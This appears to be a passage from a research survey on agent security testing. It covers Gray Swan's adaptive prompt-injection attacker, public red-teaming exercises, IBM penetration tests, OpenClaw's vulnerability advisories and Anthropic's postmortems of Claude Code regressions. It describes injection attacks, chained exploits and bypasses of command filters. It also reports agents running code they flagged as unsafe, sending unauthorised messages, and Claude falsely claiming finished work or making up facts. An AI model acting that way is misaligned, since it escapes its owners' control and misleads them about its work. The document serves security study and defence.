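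Results from fixed attacks are a poor guide to how a model handles an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from the responses of earlier Claude models. A stronger version of Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without special protection against prompt injection, 57% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, with at least one success in 38 of the scenarios. With the protection on, 13% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 36 scenarios. On the fixed benchmark's coding scenarios, the success rate against the same model without the protection was 0.3% with 15 attempts. Anthropic considers the stronger test unrealistically favourable to the attacker, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios used in the test.

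The Shade results also revealed a fault in how Anthropic's safeguards work together. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the successful attacks in the stronger test came from requests that the older model answered, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Gray Swan would have missed this effect if it had tested Fable 5.1 with the filters off.

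### Exercises open to the general public

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three exercises from late 2024 in which the non-profit Humane Intelligence looked for a wider range of testers and failures. They argue that companies' own red teams are often too uniform and favour the developers' categories of harm over those users would choose.

The first exercise, part of a NIST pilot project, took place online. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers and security specialists. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Users would immediately recognise a spoiler as a failure, although Gray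 Swan's competitions would not have rewarded one.

The organisers chose the 30 highest scorers from the first exercise for the second. At a cybersecurity conference in October 2024, these testers worked in two teams on office software that four owners had submitted. They looked for failures in six categories from a NIST list of AI risks. They also judged how useful the list was for red-teaming, which gave them some say over the categories.

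The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Wide recruitment helps here because a tester who knows a country's language and customs can recognise a stereotype that an English-speaking team would miss. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced useful data for new benchmarks and identified areas that Singapore's government is now pursuing.

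Kennedy and colleagues do not measure how much the non-specialists added. They do not report the number of failures found in any of the exercises, compare the results with those of a specialist team working on the same systems, or state how many of the 457 were specialists. Choosing the top 30 also favoured skill over variety. Most of the systems were assistants that produced text or other content, so the paper offers little evidence about what a similar group would find in an agent that edits files and runs commands.

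### How instructions and prizes steer testers

The wording of an organiser's instructions can influence what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some defined several categories of harm in detail, while others never explained what would count as harmful.

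To measure the effect of these differences, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, including the 2025 Gray Swan competition. They had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the three levels were the general category, loss of life, and one specific danger. An attacking model used each set to write 100 attacks, refined them automatically and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacking model, its method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

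Attacks succeeded more often with the most general and the most specific instructions than with those in between, and more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, but less often when they included explicit definitions. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a more advanced model as both attacker and target.

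The result for level of detail is stronger than the others because the researchers deliberately varied it within each of the five original sets of instructions, whereas length, examples and definitions came with the originals. If the instructions with definitions also differed in another way, such as tone, the experiment could not fully separate the two effects. The attackers were also AI models, and people may respond differently to the same wording. Organisers who want to compare two exercises should still check that the instructions were similar, which is possible only if both sets are public.

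Gray Swan's instructions named the exact action that the agent had to take. This made it possible to compare 13 models on the same harms, but participants could not get credit for unlisted harms. The competition offered no prize for the functional faults that made up most of the bugs Zhang and colleagues studied.

The prizes also affected how people spent their time. In 2025, Gray Swan rewarded participants for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. The first-break prizes encouraged people to try new targets, but the prizes for quantity made it worthwhile to reuse a trick that already worked. Gray Swan also divided the competition into weekly waves, and promised on its *Agent Red Teaming* page that there would be new behaviours to attack each week, "so there's always a fresh exploit to chase". Such a schedule suits attacks that succeed within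 minutes. It would be hard to award a prize for noticing a gradual regression or an agent losing track of its instructions late in a long project.

### Penetration tests of commercial agents

Competitions like Gray Swan's test models in simulated environments, but a penetration test can cover a whole product. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes two tests that Eykholt, Kirat and their colleagues at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products. The team wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had kept these products free of the weaknesses that researchers had often found in open-source agents.

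The first product reads bug reports on GitHub, finds the relevant code and proposes a fix. It starts work when the owner of the code tags a report for it. The testers had the product's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack. They considered what a contributor could do who could write bug reports but not change the code. This contributor could mislead the agent into proposing a harmful change, or gain control of the environment in which the agent ran and from there reach stored copies of other repositories that used the service. Having the source code made the tests faster, but the testers thought a determined attacker could have learned much the same without it.

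The second product is a platform where users build their own agents and give them tools. The testers found that users could run any code on the provider's servers, with too little separation from the rest of the system. They also found security certificates and the addresses of internal services on those servers. Data remained in storage after a session ended, so one user might have been able to read another's. In one test the model flagged a piece of code as possibly unsafe and ran it anyway.

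Eykholt and colleagues then asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The team behind the first product said that users who tagged a bug report for the agent were consenting to everything it did. But the testers had been able to hide instructions that the agent received and a person reading the page would not see. The developers also had lists of allowed and banned commands, which failed because some of the allowed commands could do more than the developers had realised. Finally, they trusted the monitoring on their existing cloud servers, but it raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from inside the company's own systems.

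Commercial review had not removed the familiar flaws from these two products. Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are in commercial agents, and the team did not run an equivalent test on an open-source agent. Eykholt and colleagues did study OpenClaw's design as of February 2026. It had several layers of protection, including some that the two commercial products had lacked, but its main session still ran without isolation by default. The comparison gives no reason to assume that a closed product is safer than an open one.

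Penetration testers have more freedom than competitors to combine several small weaknesses and see what attacks they allow. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 test in which CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and browse the web for its user. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When its testers combined them with prompt injection, they could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

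The UK AI Security Institute had even deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, models with some restrictions removed and the reasoning of its monitoring systems. The company also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week between May and August 2025, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its product settings, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. OpenAI said some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this access.

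Findings from competitions lead less directly to fixes. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks on its own models, which the company can use to train the next version. But Dziemian and colleagues do not trace any attack to a specific fix, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in newer models came from the competitions.

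## What users and researchers reported about OpenClaw

Researchers can often trace a fault in OpenClaw to the code change that repaired it, because the project publishes its harness, issue tracker and security advisories (notices that describe a vulnerability, its severity and its fix). OpenClaw also attracted an unusual number of testers. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the project gained more than 200,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within weeks of its relaunch under that name in January 2026. When the project was five months old, Peter Steinberger counted nearly 2,000 contributors and close to 30,000 pull requests, in a talk that AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* summarises.

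*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub had reviewed 629 OpenClaw advisories by 23 September 2026, more than for any other project. TensorFlow, a much older machine-learning library, came second with 421. No other agent has as full a public record of mass testing.

### When the advisories came and what they concerned

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified 470 advisories from the period 31 January to 15 April 2026. They distinguish three waves: 73 advisories by 16 February (about four a day), 150 more by the end of that month (about 12 or 13 a day), and 247 from March to mid-April (about five a day).

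The first 73 published advisories for OpenClaw have been described as the result of a coordinated audit, but the credits suggest a looser effort. AISLE, a security company, found that its own researchers were credited with 15, the next most credited reporter with nine, and people outside the top six with 31 in total.

New advisories kept coming at a similar rate through the spring. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a University at Buffalo study, collected 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by 15 May, which means about four new ones a day after mid-April. The September figure of 629 covers only advisories that GitHub had reviewed, so the small difference between the two totals is not evidence of a slowdown.

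The 470 advisories in the Texas A&M study fall into these groups:

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | February snapshot | 15 April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging adapters | Receive instructions from 15 services, such as WhatsApp and Telegram | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | Decides which commands the agent may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
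| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's decisions into actions on files, browsers and the system | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Isolates the agent's work from the rest of the computer | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add functions that other people have written | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | Holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
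| Total | | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway had the most flaws and the most serious ones. Seven of its advisories were critical, meaning they scored at least 9 out of 10 for severity, and 47 were high. Across the 446 advisories for which Zhang and colleagues at Buffalo recovered the vulnerable code, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low, so about a third were high or critical. The most common weakness, with 77 cases, was faulty authorization, in which the program lets someone do something they have no right to do.

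Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, where prompt injection takes place, whereas Gray Swan's later competition tested only prompt injection. The difference probably arises because advisories are meant for flaws that developers can fix. Some of the 11 describe functions that put an outsider's text among the model's instructions. Developers can repair those functions, but they cannot patch a model's general tendency to obey planted text.

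### Scattered trust checks

Each component of OpenClaw, and often each function within a component, made its own check of whom to trust, rather than relying on a single shared check. Suwansathit and colleagues consider this the dominant structural pattern in the 470 advisories.

An OpenClaw owner can list the people who may give the agent instructions. Thirteen advisories from the February snapshot describe messaging adapters that checked senders against that list by display name or username, which people can change or give up, instead of by the permanent account number that the messaging service assigns. A stranger could then pass for someone the owner trusted. Developers had made this mistake separately for Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, iMessage and other services. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

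The project's own tests had missed the problem because they were written to expect this behavior. One Telegram test checked that the agent accepted messages from a username on the owner's list. Since the repair, the same test checks that the agent blocks them. Such tests show whether a program does what its developers intended. Someone still has to consider whether the intended behavior is safe, and a person who did not write the feature may be more likely to do so.

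Without a common check, attackers could also combine small faults. Two weaknesses could each lead OpenClaw to send its access credential to an outsider, and a third let anyone with that credential rewrite the list of approved commands. The advisories rated these flaws moderate or high, but together they gave an attacker control of the user's computer. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent also depended on combining flaws. Anyone who reads advisories one at a time, as maintainers under pressure tend to do, may underestimate what an attacker can do with several flaws together.

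### What people reported on Reddit and GitHub

Advisories omit much of what ordinary users experience. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Toronto studied Reddit discussions and GitHub issues instead in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*.

The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums from January to July 2026. Two language models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B, screened the posts, with instructions to keep any that might be relevant. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. The researchers read all of these and kept the 162 (13%) that described a concrete security concern.

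To check for relevant posts that the filter had missed, Akhond and colleagues read 200 that both models had rejected and found none. But that result is still compatible with a miss rate of about 1.5%. Across the roughly 24,000 discarded posts, that rate would mean the filter missed about 360 relevant posts, more than twice as many as the study kept. Akhond and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds.

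The researchers also had to check GitHub's security labels. Of the 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's tracker, they kept 180 and dropped the rest, which did not describe a concrete weakness.

Two coders independently judged each post, issue and suggested remedy, and a third settled their differences. The two agreed exactly on 96.6% of 885 items. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.875 to 0.920. The coders evidently understood the reports in the same way, but their agreement does not show that the reports are accurate.

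The York team then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weaknesses, and found 521 weaknesses of 59 types. Access problems, such as missing logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3%. Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18.4%, injection of untrusted input for 16.7%, and unsafe execution, often through third-party skills, for 11.7%. The rest concerned stored credentials, network settings, uncontrolled resource use, and poor monitoring.

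These are percentages of weaknesses, and one report could contain several. Reddit posts described two weaknesses on average, and GitHub issues barely more than one, so Reddit supplied 47% of the reports but 63% of the weaknesses. One post complained of an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, credentials in plain text and insufficient logs. A few long complaints like this can affect the totals more than a larger number of precise bug reports.

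Reddit users mostly described what went wrong when they ran the agent. One user connected it to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent repeated a failing step overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) in six hours. People who wrote GitHub issues more often identified a fault in the code, such as missing input validation. One issue was about approval requests that were easy to miss, and the developers responded with a panel that shows each pending action and waits for explicit approval.

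Neither of those Reddit complaints would necessarily have led to an advisory, because both problems could have happened without an attacker and with the code working as intended. But users are unlikely to notice a missing permission check that nobody has abused yet, and their Reddit posts may lack the settings and logs a developer needs to find a cause. A company that watched only its issue tracker would learn about faults in good technical detail but might miss some of the harm.

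Reddit users also suggested remedies to each other, and Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 of them from 1,787 comments on the 162 posts. The most common, at 27%, was to give the agent fewer permissions, for instance a GitHub credential that only lets it propose changes. Another 17% recommended isolating it, for example in a container that can read files but not change them. Monitoring made up 14% and caution with plugins and skills 12%. Protecting credentials, requiring human approval and restricting network access accounted for about 10% each.

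The researchers did not test whether these remedies work, but most are standard security practice. Akhond and colleagues infer that users were making up for missing safeguards that OpenClaw should have included. Some of the advice, such as running the agent in a container, requires skills that many OpenClaw users may lack.

### Why the counts do not measure danger

From 10 January to 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 private vulnerability reports, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Reports that claimed critical severity had the highest rejection rate, with 95 of 109 closed as invalid. Some reported only that the agent can run commands, which it is designed to do.

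The maintainers decide which reports are valid, and their decisions depend on what they think OpenClaw is for. They design it for one trusted person per agent. If several people share an agent, they also share its access to files and accounts, which the maintainers call "the design, not a hidden auth bug". An office is still at risk if colleagues who should not see each other's files share an agent, but the maintainers will not count its complaint as a valid report. They would treat the same behaviour as a vulnerability if they had promised to keep users apart.

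Attention also raises the number of reported vulnerabilities. IBM attributes the early scrutiny to OpenClaw's popularity, and security companies gain publicity from what they find there. AISLE announced its tally of 15 under a title calling itself the "#1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures". An agent with equally bad code that attracted little attention would have a much shorter list. Duplicates also inflate some lists. The OpenClaw catalogue kept by Corgea, another security company, includes entries marked "Duplicate Advisory" alongside ordinary ones.

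Disclosure habits make even larger differences. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and a flaw can have a GitHub advisory without one. According to daily.dev, after OpenClaw had published over 200 advisories in three weeks, the company VulnCheck tried to claim 170 of them in bulk to give them CVE numbers. MITRE, which runs the catalogue, rejected this as a misuse of the process. Many companies' security software searches for CVE numbers, so it would have missed those 170 flaws even though they were public on GitHub.

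Counts of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities over roughly the same months differ widely. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed over 100 advisories and more than ten CVEs within five months of OpenClaw's rise to fame. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, counts 433 CVEs in the five months after the software's release, which it converts to 2.6 "security failures per day". The division is correct, but the result is the rate at which people published CVE records. Many of the flaws may have been in the code for months, and some may never have put a user at risk.

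Severity scores don't measure how much risk users faced, because they leave out how people use the software. AI Engineer reports that Steinberger gave the example of a flaw with the maximum score that mattered only in a configuration hardly anyone used. Another alarming flaw required users to expose a credential in a way that conflicted with the recommended private setup. His point about scores is reasonable, but many users ignored the recommendation. Li and colleagues cite estimates of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, of which over 15,000 could be taken over through known flaws. These figures are a better indication of danger than the number of advisories, but they don't show how many owners were harmed.

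In February, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and published the failures as *Agents of Chaos*. The OpenClaw project objects that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and the sandbox and given the agents broad access to the system. The results could still show the risks to users who set up their agents the same way, but not the risks of the default settings.

Most of this evidence comes from reports that researchers have read but not reproduced. Akhond and colleagues state that they did not confirm whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses they classified. Suwansathit and colleagues closely examined the fixes for selected flaws, which is good evidence that those flaws existed, and classified the rest from the advisories.

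### Whether fixes kept pace

A project usually publishes an advisory when it has a fix, so the number of published advisories can't show whether there is a backlog. Other evidence of a backlog is mixed. Advisories from late February arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the earlier ones. Maintainers had closed 137 of the 180 GitHub issues in the York study by the time the researchers collected them, but a maintainer can close an issue without fixing the problem.

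Outsiders also have trouble checking the fixes. Zhang and colleagues at Buffalo could not find the code change for 130 of the 602 advisories (22%). Those fixes may well exist, but a user who wants to verify one has to search for it.

A published fix can also fail, so a closed advisory does not prove that a flaw was repaired. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, ran test attacks against the versions that advisories listed as safe. In 94 cases the attack still worked. The fix was not always at fault, since some advisories, for example, gave the wrong version number. But for two popular packages, the attack worked even on the latest release. The benchmark covers npm packages in general, so it gives no failure rate for OpenClaw.

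OpenClaw says it accepted regressions and removed some features to tighten security quickly, mostly against threats that arise when several people use one agent. It says most users never face those threats. People who ran the agent alone on a home computer lost convenience for the benefit of companies that had put it into production.

By late summer there was better evidence of progress. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under an OpenAI initiative called Patch the Planet, using AI tools and then human review. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the firm confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high in severity and none critical, and that OpenClaw fixed all the ones it could act on. One audit cannot rule out critical flaws, but a systematic search by specialists that finds none is stronger evidence than a decline in volunteers' reports, which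 might only mean that the volunteers had lost interest.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). It also stored credentials in a dedicated place on the user's computer without encrypting them.

### Whether the same fault kept returning

OpenClaw's developers repaired the early identity flaws one adapter at a time, and similar flaws kept appearing. The clearest case is a WhatsApp flaw described in the tracker of NixOS, a version of Linux. A WhatsApp group's identifier could pass a check meant for trusted individual senders in versions from 2026.3.22 until the repair in 2026.6.6. The developers had corrected the comparable Telegram and Nextcloud Talk checks in February, so this flaw apparently entered the program after they knew about the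 problem. On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a new high-severity flaw in the Slack adapter, again a missing authorization check.

The command filter had a similar history. It checked commands by their text, but the shell, the program that runs them, may interpret the same text differently. Between 22 and 24 February, developers fixed three ways around the filter as separate bugs. Advisories about the filter then rose from 46 in the February snapshot to 77 in April. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that adding forbidden patterns cannot solve this, and that the filter has to determine what the shell will do.

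Researchers who learn of one flaw look for others like it, as Anderson observed of attacks on cash-machine processors. A growing number of similar advisories may therefore reflect the discovery of old flaws, and does not prove that developers keep repeating a mistake. The Buffalo study offers a partial test. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two source-code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using only the 229 advisories in their sample from before 1 April, then tried the rules on 217 later ones. The Semgrep rules detected 65.5% of the earlier flaws and 66.8% of the later ones. The CodeQL rules detected 79.0% and 75.1%.

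Detection should have dropped sharply if the later flaws had been of a new kind. However, the criterion was generous, because any alarm in a file changed by the fix counted as a detection. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code in June and checked 50 of the alarms, only six were real. The result supports the view that old types of flaw persisted, but cannot show when each flaw entered the code.

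Trail of Bits found related problems months later. Permissions did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next, OpenClaw sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, and it sometimes checked one resource and then used another. ClawBeat adds that a long-running agent could keep access that its owner had withdrawn. Repairing each faulty check had made OpenClaw safer, but it still lacked the common system of permissions that the Texas A&M researchers had recommended in April.

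### What carries over to commercial products

Some companies build products directly on OpenClaw. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside five such products: Zhipu's AutoClaw, Tencent's QClaw, Moonshot's KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw. They ran 205 test cases in 13 categories of attack and found substantial risk in all six agents.

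The companies' additions to OpenClaw changed the risk, so a KimiClaw customer can't assume that it is as safe, or as unsafe, as the open project it is built on. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other computers succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw. The choice of model also mattered. Within OpenClaw, attempts to smuggle out data succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4 Mini. Categories averaged only about 16 cases, so small differences between these percentages mean little, but the gap between 8% and 67% is probably too wide to be chance.

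Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have their own harnesses, so an OpenClaw advisory does not imply a flaw in any of them. But some design problems recur across products. Lists of allowed commands, for example, also failed in IBM's penetration tests. Any coding agent that runs some commands without asking its user needs a way to tell which ones are safe, and OpenClaw's experience suggests that checking a command's text is not enough.

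The gateway and the messaging adapters accounted for half of the 470 advisories. An agent that takes instructions only from its owner's terminal has no close equivalent to either, but a company that lets users direct its agent from a phone or a group chat must solve the same problem of identifying the sender. The Reddit complaints may apply to more products, because any agent with the necessary permissions can send an unwanted message or repeat a failing task all night if its owner isn't watching.

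## How users traced two declines in Claude's quality

Users of Claude Code noticed a real decline in Claude's quality in August 2025 and another in the spring of 2026, both times before Anthropic had acknowledged a problem. Researchers traced faults in OpenClaw to the code changes behind them, but Claude Code's users can only compare the product with their memory of it or with their own logs. Anthropic later published a postmortem of each decline, explaining what had failed and why it had taken so long to find out.

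### Three server bugs in August 2025

In early August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the complaints it always receives. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

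The first decline began on 5 August, when Anthropic's servers started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to machines set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong machines, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. Among requests made through Amazon's cloud service, the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18%.

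The second bug was a faulty configuration on the Google-designed chips that run some of Anthropic's models. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third bug affected how the servers choose each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks from the most probable ones. To find those quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and when the server was handling certain numbers of requests together. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault. In late August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had repaired the underlying problem, and this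 exposed the fault. It appeared or vanished depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

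### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bugs

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks on a change, has engineers try it out, and releases it to a small group first. The benchmarks did not detect these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Rare faults also have little effect on an average. If a misrouted request failed 20 percentage points more often than a normal one (an invented figure), misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by 0.16 points. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, the drop would be 3.2 points, no more than the difference Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs of the same agent. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It had also not been running quality tests continuously on the live service, where the misrouting took place.

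Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback. The engineers knew that people were unhappy but often could not see the answers they were complaining about, which made the faults hard to reproduce. A report sent through the program's feedback command is more useful to Anthropic than an angry post because it includes the conversation.

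The company also had no clear way to match complaints with its recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a seemingly ordinary server change made that day. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports contradicted each other and looked random.

### The changes of spring 2026

The causes that Anthropic identified in 2026 were three changes to Claude Code's harness, which it described in a postmortem published on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

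On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. Users had complained that Opus 4.6, released in February, sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. A dialog in the program explained the change. When users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium.

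On 26 March, the company released an update meant to make idle sessions cheaper and quicker to resume. A bug in the update made Claude lose the record of its reasoning.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD who leads engineers working on open-source AI compilers, reported the decline on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April. Anthropic raised the default effort again the next day and fixed the reasoning bug on 10 April.

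Anthropic introduced another fault on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a line to the system prompt to restrain it. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of these, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse with the new line. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

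### What Laurenzo's logs showed

Laurenzo wrote that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* lists her complaints, including that Claude ignored instructions and said it had finished work when it had not. She said the decline began in February.

Her evidence came from the logs of a collaborator, Ben Vanik. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Vanik (2026) analysed 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Vanik also interrupted Claude more often, up from 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the earlier period to 5.9 in the later one.

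Some commenters distrusted the report because Claude, the model that was supposedly failing, had done the analysis and written it. That is a good reason to be careful with the report's interpretations, but it matters less for the counts of reads and edits, which anyone with the logs could check with a script.

The logs have more serious limits. They come from one team doing difficult systems programming under a rulebook of more than 5,000 words. Claude deleted Vanik's detailed January logs, so the baseline covers only two weeks. The report's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in those weeks, or 83 a day, compared with roughly 620 a day between 13 February and 7 March. In early March, Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. A team that starts new projects may need fewer reads per edit even if Claude has not changed.

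Some of the report's most widely repeated figures are its weakest. Vanik wrote a script that caught Claude trying to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask needless permission. It went off 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before, but he wrote it in response to this behaviour, so it was not running during the good weeks. The report also estimates that the same human effort cost $345 in February and $42,121 in March at list prices, because requests to the model had risen 80-fold. For February it counts 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests. Since a prompt normally needs at least one request, the February request count is probably incomplete and the true increase much smaller.

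The weekly figures are more informative than the two averages, because they can be set against the dates of known changes:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 (logs start on 30 January) | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 begins deciding for itself how long to think |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
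| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; reasoning starts to disappear from users' logs |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Reasoning fully hidden from logs |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning bug released |
| 30 March | 1.6 (logs end on 1 April) | |

### Cherny's reply

*An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) recounts the exchange on GitHub. Cherny rejected the report's suggestion that Anthropic had cut Claude's reasoning and hidden the fact. He wrote that, to save time, the company had stopped showing the reasoning, and that this did not affect how much reasoning the model did. He pointed instead to two changes that Anthropic had already made public, the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking". The latter, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, lets the model set the length of its thinking on each turn instead of giving it a fixed budget. Users who wanted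 more reasoning could raise the effort setting and switch off adaptive thinking.

A user asked Cherny whether he indeed knew of no internal changes that could have caused the regression, and he answered, "Confirmed." By then the reasoning bug had been in the product for 11 days. Cherny may well have been unaware of it, since Anthropic says it took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Laurenzo replied that no combination of effort settings had fixed the problem in her team's tests. Cherny closed the issue as completed, but then found evidence supporting her in five sessions from a user who had already been on high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a list of software packages, while its answers were correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny concluded in a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that adaptive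 thinking was giving too little reasoning to some turns, and said that his team was investigating. One reader asked whether he would now reopen the issue he had "incorrectly closed".

Those five sessions changed Cherny's diagnosis within a day. Thousands of comments had not changed it, because a complaint that Claude has become lazy does not show which turn went wrong or how much the model had reasoned before that turn.

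### Detecting a decline and explaining it

Users with good records of their own work can detect a regression by showing that the product does worse than before. Explaining the regression means identifying the change that caused it, which usually requires knowing what the company changed, when and for whom. Only Anthropic has all of this information.

Laurenzo's report also argued that Claude was reasoning less and that Anthropic had concealed this by removing the reasoning from users' logs. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, and where the reasoning was still visible, the signature's length closely tracked the text's length (a correlation of 0.971). Laurenzo therefore used the signatures to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. The typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March,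 when all the reasoning was hidden, the estimate was about 600. The lack of a further fall fits Cherny's claim that hiding the reasoning changed only the display.

The report also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. The typical signature in the best hour of the day was 8.8 times as long as in the worst hour, up from 2.6 times before the reasoning disappeared. But the best hour contained only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another that had only 50, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before. A developer's blog post, *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), repeated the 8.8 figure as a sign of rationing, although its author was otherwise sceptical of the report's theories.

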